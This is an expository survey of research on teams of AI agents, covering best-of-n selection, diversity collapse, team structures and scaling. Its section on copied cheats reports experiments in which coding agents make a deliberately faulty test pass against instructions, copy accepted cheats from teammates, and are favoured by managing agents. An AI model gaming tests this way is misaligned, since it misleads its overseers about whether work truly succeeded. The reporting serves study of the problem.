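With graded scores, extra runs can make results worse, as Yano and Ishibashi proved. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports this for learned scorers on school maths, where accuracy first rises with n and then falls. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that as the pool of candidate robot actions grew, selection increasingly favoured actions with overestimated scores. Choosing at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be picked, reduced the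 problem only modestly.

### When agents copy a cheat

Agents can also deliberately exploit a flaw in the verifier, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how this spreads. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass it. Vaid told them not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

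In the main experiments, with GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% of agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The rise from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of seeing the cheat, because team agents were also told that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone were told this, 44% cheated. A later experiment kept the instructions the same and varied only the number of accepted cheats that agents could see.

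| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One accepted cheat was therefore enough to make most agents cheat. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat.

Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. Agents reviewing others' code rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. The rejected code may have shown them how to pass the test. Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

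Vaid also planted a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but to only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

These experiments made cheating unusually attractive, because honest work could never pass. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied problems that agents could also solve honestly. In their model, each agent reads k earlier solutions that passed. It solves the problem honestly with probability u, and copies a cheat with probability θ if one of the k solutions is a cheat. While cheats are rare, their share of passing solutions is multiplied at each step by about

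R = kθ / u.

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, cheats die out if agents solve the problem 80% of the time (R = 0.63) and multiply if they solve it 20% of the time (R = 2.5). In the experiments, across the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats, but on hard tasks cheats persisted in several chains of agents and increased in some. When one agent combined several candidates into a final program, cheats almost never survived if an honest candidate had also passed.

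The models behaved differently from those in Vaid's tests. Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of cheat up to 85% of the time, while GPT-5.5 hardly ever did so on its first attempt. The two studies used different model versions and cheats, so a user can't assume that any developer's models are safe.

Orchestrated teams also risk favoring agents that cheat. Hu and colleagues found that several managing agents gave more work to a cheating agent than to an honest version of the same model, because the cheating agent's record of passing looked better.

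A cheat can reach the final result even when agents work independently. If each run has a 7% chance of cheating and only cheats can pass, there is a 90% chance that at least one of 32 independent runs will cheat, and the verifier will then select a cheat. But about 30 of the 32 runs would still be honest, so a user who discovered the verifier's flaw could score them again with a better test. If nearly every agent in a team had copied the cheat, the user would have little honest work to rescore.

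Park and colleagues require someone to reproduce a result before others adopt it. This protects against lucky measurements, but not against cheats, which would get the same score again. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Splitting agents into separate teams, as Wang and colleagues do, would confine a cheat to the team that found it. The user would still need a second check on the winner, because the cheating team would probably have the highest score.

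## Whether communication makes agents alike

Agents that copy a teammate's cheat also copy honest solutions, and this can lower a team's performance even when every copied solution is sound. If all the agents refine the same idea, the team can't do better than that idea allows, while independent agents might have found a better one.

The loss matters most when only the best result counts. In the normal model of best-of-n, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, suppose the scores of any two agents have correlation ρ. Each score then has a part that all the agents share and a part of its own, and choosing the best agent exploits only the second part:

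E[best of k] = μ + σ √(1 − ρ) a_k,

where a_k is again the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. With ten agents, selection adds 1.54σ to the average if their scores are uncorrelated, 1.09σ if ρ = 0.5 and 0.49σ if ρ = 0.9. As with copying in simulated human networks, a study that reports only averages would miss this loss, since the average here stays at μ. Communication can still pay for itself by raising μ. In this example, ten agents with ρ = 0.5 come out ahead if talking raises their average score by more than 0.45σ.

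### The interaction tax

In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) argue that agents lose their variety as soon as they read one another's complete solutions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 11 tasks, such as packing circles into a square and planning short routes between cities. A program scored every solution, and each run was limited to 200,000 tokens and ten minutes. On most tasks, scores ran from 0 for a trivial solution to 1 for the best known one.

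They compared several kinds of communicating team with the same agents working independently. In a chain, each agent revises the previous agent's solution. In a review loop, one agent solves the problem, another criticises the solution and a third revises it. They also tested debate and mixture-of-agents, which here used three independent proposals and one final call. The table shows each method's average gain or loss over eight tasks, relative to the independent result. The last two columns, calculated from the task-by-task results, leave out one task.

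| Method | Copies of one model | Mixed models | Copies, without the Erdős task | Mixed, without the Erdős task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | +0.051 | −0.024 | −0.003 | −0.014 |
| Review loop | +0.044 | −0.035 | +0.003 | +0.001 |
| Debate | +0.012 | −0.078 | −0.007 | −0.109 |
| Mixture-of-agents | +0.012 | +0.016 | +0.003 | +0.009 |

With all eight tasks included, the first three methods helped copies of one model and hurt mixed teams. Ann and colleagues explain that mixed teams have more variety to lose. But the pattern for chains and review loops comes almost entirely from one problem, named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, which asks for a function that overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of itself. GPT-4o gave the same constant function in every run, which scored 0.71, while Claude and Gemini averaged about 0.13 and 0.14. An independent mixed team therefore already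 had a good answer, and communication could only lower its score. Copies of Gemini had more to gain, and review raised their score by making them more alike, leading them to that same constant function in 12 of 15 runs.

Debate's result depends more on a different task, in which agents look for a set of numbers whose differences cover a whole range. On that task, debate added 0.31 for copies of one model and took away 0.14 from mixed teams. The main experiment had only five runs per setting, so a result that depends on one or two tasks is fragile. The table also compares each team with its own independent result, which is often higher for mixed teams, so it doesn't show that a communicating mixed team does worse than communicating copies.

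The benefit of mixing models depends on the Erdős task too. In a separate test on three tasks with ten runs per setting, mixing raised scores by 0.188 on average. Without the Erdős task the gain was 0.014, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The average distance between solutions fell from 0.315 before interaction to 0.229 after it, which is the most direct evidence of convergence. But according to the paper's appendix, both figures are for mixture-of-agents, before and after the final call, and that method supposedly avoids the tax. The figure for debate was 0.312. Debate does show some signs of convergence. On the number-set task, the distance between a mixed team's successive solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.48 over three rounds, while for copies of one model it fell from 0.95 to 0.89. But smaller changes between rounds could also mean that the agents were refining a good idea.

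Ann and colleagues found that criticism sometimes helped mixed teams a great deal. In one task, agents choose valuable items to carry under a weight limit, and an overweight selection is easy to notice and fix. Mixed debates reached a valid solution in all ten runs, while debates among copies did so in two. In another task, agents build a large set of numbers up to 100 in which no three are evenly spaced, and they have to search the set to find three that break the rule. Mixed debates failed in all ten runs of this task, while debates among copies succeeded in six. Ann and colleagues conclude that criticism helps when the fault is easy to locate.

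Their tests with Gemini alone complicate this explanation. Best-of-eight sampling never produced a valid solution to either task in 15 runs. With a review loop, Gemini produced 7 valid solutions to the weight problem and 11 to the spacing problem, so criticism helped more on the spacing problem, where the fault was supposedly harder to find. Criticism was less useful on two tasks where almost any solution gets a meaningful score, and the first round made the solution worse in 17 of 30 runs.

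Ten minutes may also be too short for the benefits of sharing to appear. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* that reading full solutions makes agents more alike immediately, while the gains from spreading improvements build up over a long run. This could explain why Park and colleagues found large gains from sharing in runs lasting three hours to four days.

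### Discussions without a scorer

Agents that discuss open questions have no score to tell them which ideas deserve to survive. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of agents discuss 20 research topics and produce more than 10,000 proposals. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains:

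V = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i),

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities between the proposals, scaled to add up to 1. A set of identical proposals scores 1. A set that consists of two equally large groups of identical proposals, with nothing in common between the groups, has two eigenvalues of 1/2 and scores 2.

As groups grew from three agents to seven, their proposals became only slightly more varied. The score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 to 0.47, which corresponds to total scores of about 3.1 and 3.3. There is little reason to expect the total to grow in proportion to group size, because it compares proposals from separate discussions, and each discussion ended in one proposal however many agents took part.

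Roles made a much larger difference. Groups of agents playing junior researchers scored 8.08 for variety, while groups of experts from different fields scored 4.65. A language-model judge rated the experts' proposals slightly higher (8.50 out of 10, against 7.88). Agents playing senior researchers were more varied than juniors when they talked as equals, so expertise alone did not cause the lower variety.

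Two changes to the discussion preserved variety. When agents wrote down ideas before reading anyone else's, they started with the most varied set. When they were split into subgroups, variety recovered midway and criticism was more sustained. Both changes resemble arrangements that worked for human groups, but they did not work for every model. Subgroups seemed to reduce variety with o1-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, and GPT-5.1's proposals stayed within a narrow range under every arrangement. The proposals also had no objective score, so the experiment can't show whether the best idea in a more varied set was any better.

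Agents can become more alike even without influencing one another, because a model that keeps rewriting its own answer may drift towards its usual opinion. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, separated this drift from the effect of conversation. They gave 25 agents different characters and starting views on a contested topic. In each of ten rounds, agents in the communicating groups read their own last reply and their neighbours' replies, while agents in the control read only their own.

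Agents working alone lost 44% of the variance in their views on average. Groups ended with less variance than the same agents alone in 98 of 108 runs, so conversation caused a further loss. In 53 runs, every agent that still held a view ended on the same side, so conversation did not lead to compromise. Fadel and colleagues tried three remedies, including private replies and hiding which agent made each argument. These preserved some variance in most runs but usually delayed the loss by only about one round.

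That study used small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and asked opinion questions, which have no right answer. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Evans, 2026) found a similar loss of variety across several model families in conversations of 200 to 1,000 rounds. Thirteen interventions, from sampling settings to reinforcement learning, did not reliably restore variety. However, these conversations had no outside input, whereas a scorer can show an agent that an unpopular approach works.

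### Are independent copies already alike?

Defenders of communication can reply that copies of one model have little variety to lose. Anthropic gives several examples. In an early version of an experiment where agents built a game together, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time named their branch "mvp-game-loop". A branch is a separate line of work in the project's version history. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself.

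If independent agents all start with the same idea, communication could make them more varied by showing each one which approaches the others have taken. Park and colleagues' rule against claiming a peer's approach is meant to encourage this variety. But the ability to communicate is not enough by itself. The agents that built ray tracers and compilers could communicate and still duplicated one another's projects and failures.

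Agents that share a first choice may also end up with different solutions. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran eight independent copies of an agent on a programming-contest problem. The copies' best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and the gaps remained after considerable extra computing. A language model then compared the agents' programs three at a time, judging which of two took an approach more like the third's. A map based on these judgments showed five clusters, which Cai and colleagues call idea basins, and each agent mostly stayed in one region. The number five is somewhat arbitrary because the user sets how many clusters the method finds. The spread in scores doesn't depend on the map, and it shows that copies can differ in ways that matter for best-of-n.

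How much copies of the same model differ seems to depend on how hard the task is. Cai and colleagues tested this with three sizes of Qwen3.5 model on logic puzzles of 10 to 100,000 variables. Copies of a model scored about the same when a puzzle was easy or far too hard. Their scores varied most when the model scored about halfway between random guessing and a strong conventional solver. Independent runs therefore help most on problems that a model can partly solve.

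Mixing models may not add much more variety than sampling one model repeatedly. Ann and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.315 between proposals from three different models and 0.312 between repeated samples from one model. Mixing helps when one model has an ability that the others lack, as GPT-4o showed with its constant function on the Erdős task.

### Starting again from the best solution

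An agent's own history can narrow its search as much as its peers can. Tan and colleagues ran a single agent, four independent agents and a communicating team of four on several optimization tasks, and in most cases progress became very slow. On a task that required fast code for a simulated processor, single agents ended 532 of 763 turns without proposing any change, nearly always because they had concluded that no more progress was possible. One agent declared 1,710 processor cycles the practical limit, but it later reached 1,644, and a team reached 1,077.

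Their remedy, called forgetting, is to discard every agent's conversation and all earlier solutions except the best one. Fresh agents then start from that solution. Tan and colleagues tested this on runs that had stalled on a geometric puzzle from a programming contest. They let each agent make 30 more proposals, either after forgetting or without it.

| Set-up | Gain from continuing | Gain after forgetting | Cost of continuing → forgetting |
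|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% | $6.66 → $3.44 |
| Four independent agents | 1.9% | 7.0% | $27.51 → $13.97 |
| Team of four | 1.4% | 9.2% | $24.67 → $15.32 |

Forgetting worked better in all three set-ups and cost much less, because the agents no longer had to reread long histories. It also helped agents that had never communicated, so copying between agents can't be the main cause of the stall. In the first ten proposals after the split, agents that had forgotten typically changed 40 lines of code, compared with six for agents that had not.

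The team gained the most, but this is weak evidence that forgetting helps teams most. The comparison covers one task with three repeats, and the team's gain had a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points. The independent agents also started from a better solution. After forgetting, they averaged about 1.05 million points, slightly more than the team's 1.04 million.

The same problem affects the study's main result. Across four tasks, teams that forgot three times beat four independent agents by 10% on average with the same budget. The independent agents never forgot, so that 10% combines the effects of forgetting and communication. Before the first reset, the team was 13% ahead with an equal budget on one task and slightly behind on another.

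One run does show how the two could work together. After a reset, an agent on the processor task tried a new way of reading data. Its first attempt took 1,409 cycles, slower than the team's best of 1,201, and its second only matched that best. The agent then borrowed a small trick from a teammate's code and reached 1,136. An agent with a long history might never have tried such a large change, and without the teammate's trick this agent might have abandoned it.

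Fork-and-flush, the method that Cai and colleagues propose, gets a similar benefit without any messages. Four agents start separately, and after a fixed time the one with the best score continues alone. After a third of the budget is used, and again after two-thirds, the method copies the leader's files to four agents, each with an empty conversation, and later keeps the best of the four. Unlike forgetting, it preserves all the leader's files.

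On 13 long tasks with equal budgets, fork-and-flush averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.54 for the best of four independent runs and 0.47 for one long run. It had the highest average on every task except a code-breaking problem, where one long run did best. Branching and clearing the conversation each helped. On 11 of the tasks, one long run scored 0.45. Clearing the conversation alone raised the score to 0.55, branching alone raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71.

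Fork-and-flush beat best-of-4 because the later branches all built on the best work so far, which fully independent runs cannot do. Yet the agents working side by side never saw one another's work. On the shape-packing task that Park and colleagues also used, fork-and-flush averaged 94.4, nearly the same as the 94.5 of their best team. The models and budgets differed, so these scores don't establish which method is better. But some of the gain that Park and colleagues attribute to communication might be achievable by selecting and restarting agents instead. Cai and colleagues did not compare their method with a communicating team.

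### Exploring first and checking later

Another way to keep agents from settling on one idea is to separate searching for ideas from checking them. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, built a system that explores alternative lines of reasoning about a mathematical problem and then has a team check each promising answer. They tested it with GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level questions. Independent agents solved 35% of the problems, a team of four solved 57% and their system solved 78%.

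These results do not show that the phased system is a better use of a fixed budget. The main comparison reports solve rates but not tokens, number of attempts or costs. A system that explores many alternatives and assigns a team to check each promising answer could easily use several times as much computing as one team of four. A fair test would give independent agents the same total computing and the same help with checking their answers.

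With 23 problems, the three rates correspond to 8, 13 and 18 solutions. If the team solved everything that the independent agents did and five more, its lead could be luck, because with two equally good methods all five differences would favour the same side about one time in 16. A lead of ten problems would be much harder to explain by luck, since all ten differences would favour the same side only about one time in 500. Lattimer and colleagues therefore have good evidence that their system solves more problems, but the extra solutions could come from more computing, better checking or more varied ideas.

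### Sharing only what a peer needs

Agents could also keep their variety by sharing less. Ann and colleagues suggest exchanging scores, descriptions of methods or causes of failure instead of complete solutions, but did not test this. Two other studies used a small model to select what agents share.

Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Share*, ran several teams on the same task and gave them a common memory. After each step, a small language model decided whether to store the result. Other teams saw a short summary of each entry and could open the full text. They trained the small model by trial and error, rewarding it when the teams succeeded, with a bonus for storing entries that a team later used, and penalising it for storing too much.

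On two sets of long tasks that required web search and other tools, the shared memory made teams considerably faster than separate teams and at least as accurate. Simpler ways of sharing did not produce the same gains. Much of the benefit came from not repeating work, such as looking up the same fact twice. This kind of sharing should not reduce variety much, because two agents can use the same fact in different solutions.

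The small model has to predict what other agents will need, and a detail that seems useless now may matter an hour later. *Ask on Demand* (2026) describes a system that waits until an agent has a question. The agent states its question, the information it already has and the decision that depends on the answer. If a small model approves the request, the system searches the other agents' records and consults the agent with the most relevant evidence. That agent's model writes a reply with exact excerpts, so the agent that asked can check it.

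To train the small model, the researchers estimated how much each request was worth. They saved the state of the whole team at the moment of a request and ran the rest of the task at least five times with the request approved and five times with it denied. The estimated value is the difference in the team's average final score:

ΔR = E[R | approved] − E[R | denied].

The small model learned to approve requests that raised the score, or that left it unchanged and saved tokens. Comparing the two sets of runs is an unusually direct way to measure whether a message helps, because everything up to the request is identical in both. The comparison estimates the value of one exchange while later requests remain possible, not the value of communication as a whole.

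On tests of everyday app use and online shopping, the system did better than agents working independently and used fewer tokens than earlier methods of sharing. The saving was relative to those methods, so independent agents might narrow the gap if they received as many tokens as the communicating ones. *Ask on Demand* also relied on the agents' own confidence to pick one result from each team. A reliable verifier would make better use of the variety among independent runs and could reduce the advantage of asking.

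## How the task, the team's structure and the model's strength change the answer

In most of the experiments so far, every agent attempted the whole task. A team can also divide a task into parts, and its results then depend on whether agents can work on the parts separately, who assigns them, and how well the model coordinates with copies of itself. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements on several kinds of task. They first posted their results in December 2025, and Nature Machine Intelligence published a larger version in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The published version covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The five arrangements were:

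- a single agent
- independent agents, whose outputs go to an aggregator
- a centralized team, run by an orchestrator
- a decentralized team, in which peers debate until they agree
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some messages between peers

The table shows the single agent's average success rate on each benchmark and the relative change with two of the other arrangements.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralized team | Independent agents |
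|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | 0% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1% | −11% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50% | −70% |

The 81% gain in financial analysis was a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. Decentralized teams did best on web browsing (+9%) and office tasks (+6%). Across all benchmarks and team types, the average change was −0.3%.

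Financial analysis divides easily because one agent can read a company's regulatory filings while another follows the news and a third studies the company's operations. The Minecraft tasks require agents to craft an item, which often takes only three actions: look up the recipe, move the materials into place and craft. Centralized teams assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary.

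These losses on sequential tasks are consistent with the relay model, because sharing steps saves time only if some agents finish them much sooner than others. Looking up a recipe takes one action no matter which agent does it. The Minecraft teams also divided a fixed allowance of steps among their members, so each agent could do less than a single agent working alone.

### Combining outputs without checking them

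The poor results for independent agents are not evidence against best-of-n, because Kim and colleagues' aggregator joined the agents' outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote, and no verifier picked the best. On the Minecraft tasks, these agents succeeded 17.0% of the time, compared with 56.8% for the single agent. Best-of-n with a sound verifier and full-length runs could not average less than the single agent, because extra runs never remove a success that the verifier would recognise.

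*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), Google's account of the early results, reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from records of the runs, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They cannot mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often, because the single agent already failed about half the time. Teams' actual failure rates were about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

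The centralized teams' gains also call for some caution. Kim and colleagues gave both teams and single agents about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial on average. But centralized teams took 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and had about a third as many successes per token. Since their overall success rates were almost equal, the teams must have used about three times as many tokens in total. Nobody tested whether the best of three single agents would have matched the teams' 63.1% in financial analysis.

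### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to all 260 results and found that teams help less when a single agent already does well. Let P be the single agent's success rate and A the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The terms that involve the number of agents and the single agent's success rate are

0.040 A + 0.250 P − 0.236 P × A.

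Raising A by one unit changes the predicted score by 0.040 − 0.236 P. The change is zero at P = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. Above that point, adding agents lowers the predicted score.

The threshold is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the other coefficient is exactly right, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average success rate to 0.7 above it. The results also come from only six benchmarks, and when Kim and colleagues account for this, the interaction between P and A is no longer statistically significant.

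The threshold did well as a rule of thumb in Kim and colleagues' own check, correctly predicting whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%) across the software and command-line tasks. These cases were not entirely new, because the published regression includes both benchmarks. Each combination had only 20 tasks, so a measured success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points. The check also compared the single agent with the best of four teams, which makes a gain more likely by chance and so favours the rule wherever it predicts a gain.

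The full regression picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of combinations left out of the fit, compared with 20% for random choice. It was much less reliable at predicting actual success rates on a benchmark not used in the fit. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule in a new setting, using a plan they had registered in advance. Agents served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. In the team, one agent talked to the customer, another operated the database and a third advised on company policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 combinations of model and company, and tied in the other.

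The rule was right in 10 of the 12 combinations where the single agent was clearly above or below 45%. All ten were above 45%, where advice to always use a single agent would have been just as accurate. In the two combinations below 45%, where the rule predicts that teams will do better, they scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent. When Yang and Shi removed the teams' token limit, one of these teams matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens, and the other still scored 10 points lower.

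A better-built team might have done better. The agent that gave the orders could not see the descriptions of the database tools, and when it ordered a change to a record, the database agent followed the order exactly only a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi found a fix that raised this rate to 72% in a small trial, but they did not repeat the main experiment with it. Customer service is also hard to divide among agents, because only one of them can talk to the customer.

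### How much time dividing the work can save

For tasks that do divide, Amdahl's law gives an upper limit on the time saved. If a fraction p of the work can proceed in parallel and the rest must happen in order, s agents can finish at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast as one. Suppose a task takes one agent ten hours and is 80% parallel. Two hours of work must happen in order, and the agents can split the other eight.

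| Agents | Hours needed | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 4.8 |

Adding more agents can never make this task more than five times as fast. The law applies only when agents divide the work, so it doesn't limit best-of-n or the relay.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, November 2026) compared the law with the performance of real teams. Teams of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2 worked on coding projects with 20 parts each. In the most parallel projects, 18 parts were independent of one another, and in the most sequential, 16 depended on others.

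As the law predicts, teams saved the most time on parallel projects and almost none on sequential ones. Even on parallel projects, the typical speed-up was about 2.2, significantly below the limit. On sequential projects, when the experimenters assigned each agent's part in advance, teams used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent on average and were only 1.13 times as fast.

Across all projects, teams with assigned parts had a median speed-up of 1.36. When agents chose their own parts, the median was 0.88, so they were slower than a single agent. They edited the same file at the same time, overwrote teammates' work and started on parts that depended on unfinished ones. These teams failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned parts. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) likewise reports that two models working together did worse than one alone.

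Letting agents choose their own parts did have one advantage. Faster agents could take over unfinished work, so a slow agent delayed its teammates less. The slowest agent in a round finished a median of 1.4 seconds after the average agent, compared with 2.6 seconds in teams with assigned parts.

Mieczkowski and colleagues call the teams with assigned parts "centralized", but no agent managed them. The experimenters divided the work beforehand and already knew which parts depended on which. A language model acting as manager has to work this out, and its workers may have to wait while it does, as they did in Wang and colleagues' managed teams. The experiment is good evidence for planning a project before agents start on it, but little evidence about whether a managing agent would plan it well.

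### Six team designs compared with one agent

Even on the same task, different team designs can give very different results. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six team designs with a single agent on 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks. All the systems ran GPT-4.1 in BenchAgent, a framework built for the study that gives every system the same tools and scoring. Each score is the average of three runs.

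| Design | Overall score | Tokens, relative to single agent | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 1.27× | +16 (reasoning puzzles) | −12 (competition maths) |
| Single agent | 76.7% | 1× | | |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.34× | +22 (following instructions) | −44 (competition maths) |
| Debate | 74.7% | 1.39× | +10 (programming) | −21 (competition maths) |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 0.36× | +7 (programming) | −25 (reasoning puzzles) |
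| CAMEL | 68.6% | 0.33× | +6 (programming) | −26 (broad exam) |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 0.49× | +5 (programming) | −31 (competition maths) |

Only EvoAgent, which evolves its agents' instructions, beat the single agent overall. About two-thirds of its net gain came from the reasoning puzzles, and without them its lead falls from 3.1 points to 1.2. Fu and colleagues did not test several independent runs, so some of that lead may come from EvoAgent's extra tokens. The three lowest-scoring designs used less than half the single agent's tokens, which may explain part of their losses.

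In ChatEval, agents with different roles discuss an answer, and this discussion can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Fu and colleagues compared the first agent's answer with the team's final answer on 371 school maths problems. The team replaced a right answer with a wrong one 36 times and a wrong answer with a right one only 6 times.

On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve searching the web and reading files, the ranking changed. Jarvis, in which a controller plans the work and hands parts to executors, solved 46.7% of the tasks. The single agent solved 37.6% and used more tokens than Jarvis. EvoAgent solved 36.4% and used more than three times as many tokens as the single agent. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that managed teams do well on research that divides into parts, although each system had only one run and Jarvis solved only 15 more tasks than the single agent.

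The 45% threshold would not have predicted these results well. The single agent scored above 45% on all ten benchmarks in the main comparison, but at least one team beat it by more than four points on six of them. Picking the best of six designs exaggerates such gains, and most of the questions were short, unlike the tasks used to set the threshold. Still, the results suggest that a single agent's score is not enough for choosing a team.

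### Do stronger models need teams less?

Kim and Liu wrote in January 2026 that smarter models "accelerate" the need for multi-agent systems if the agents are arranged the right way. The title of the published paper, a few months later, claimed that capable models can outgrow collaboration. Some evidence supports each claim.

The more often a model succeeds alone, the less a team can add, even if communication does nothing. If each run succeeds 30% of the time, the best of five independent runs succeeds 83% of the time, a gain of 53 points. At 90%, the gain can't be more than 10 points. At 1%, it is only 4, so very weak models gain little too. A smaller gain from teams of stronger models is therefore not evidence that those models coordinate badly. Kim and colleagues also varied team size on web browsing. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralized teams of the stronger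 Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. In Vals AI's coding tests, a team also helped GPT 6 Sol more at medium effort than at maximum effort.

Random error can create the same pattern. A lucky run by the single agent raises its score and lowers the team's apparent gain by the same amount. Yang and Shi show that if luck accounts for a quarter of the variation in single-agent scores, and a team's true gain is the same for every model, the gain will still seem to fall by 2.5 points for every 10-point rise in the single agent's score. To avoid this, they measured each model's strength on the two companies not involved in the comparison. The team's gain then fell by 4.1 points for every 10-point rise in strength, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 15.1 to a rise of 6.8, so the result doesn't settle whether teams help stronger models less.

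The evidence that stronger models coordinate better comes mainly from Anthropic, which had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic measured the share of the agents' proposed changes that ended up in the shared code. This share fell as groups grew, steeply so for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, agents running these models proposed 876 and 980 changes. The changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned many of them. Newer models merged most of their changes.

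Two of the newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, avoided conflicts mostly because each agent kept to its own files instead of working with the others. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, merged most of its changes while also working on files that other agents had written. Giving agents fixed roles or a chief executive made little difference. The games were poor whichever model built them, and Anthropic did not compare the groups with a single agent, so better coordination may not have produced a better game.

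Newer models also handled conflict better. Anthropic had three copies of a model rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others or with no settlement. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were also much better than groups of the other models at combining facts that were each known to only one member.

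But more capable models do not always coordinate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping each other and were told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing helped these models, and explicit rules for communicating roughly doubled the results of models that were willing to cooperate but did it badly.

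The two claims are compatible, because a stronger model can be a better teammate and still have less to gain from a team on any given benchmark. Users also tend to give stronger models harder tasks, where a single agent may again fail often. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, can nearly master the ARC-AGI-3 games alone, yet one team of four still beat the best of four independent agents on Park and colleagues' digit task. A proper test would give several generations of models tasks that are equally hard for each, and compare each team with the best of as many independent runs as it has agents.

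## Communicating agents on machine-learning research

Experiments in which agents try to improve the training or accuracy of another model are the closest available test of how teams of agents would do AI research. Early work compared agents with people rather than with teams of agents. In 2024, METR gave seven machine-learning engineering tasks, called RE-Bench, to 61 human experts and to agents running that year's models. METR split the agents' time into short independent runs and kept the best run. With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts narrowly led. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

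Those models are long out of date, but the pattern illustrates a limit of best-of-n. An expert in the eighth hour could use everything they had learned in the first seven, while each new agent run started from nothing. Later experiments let agents read results from earlier runs or from runs still in progress.

### Laboratories that share papers

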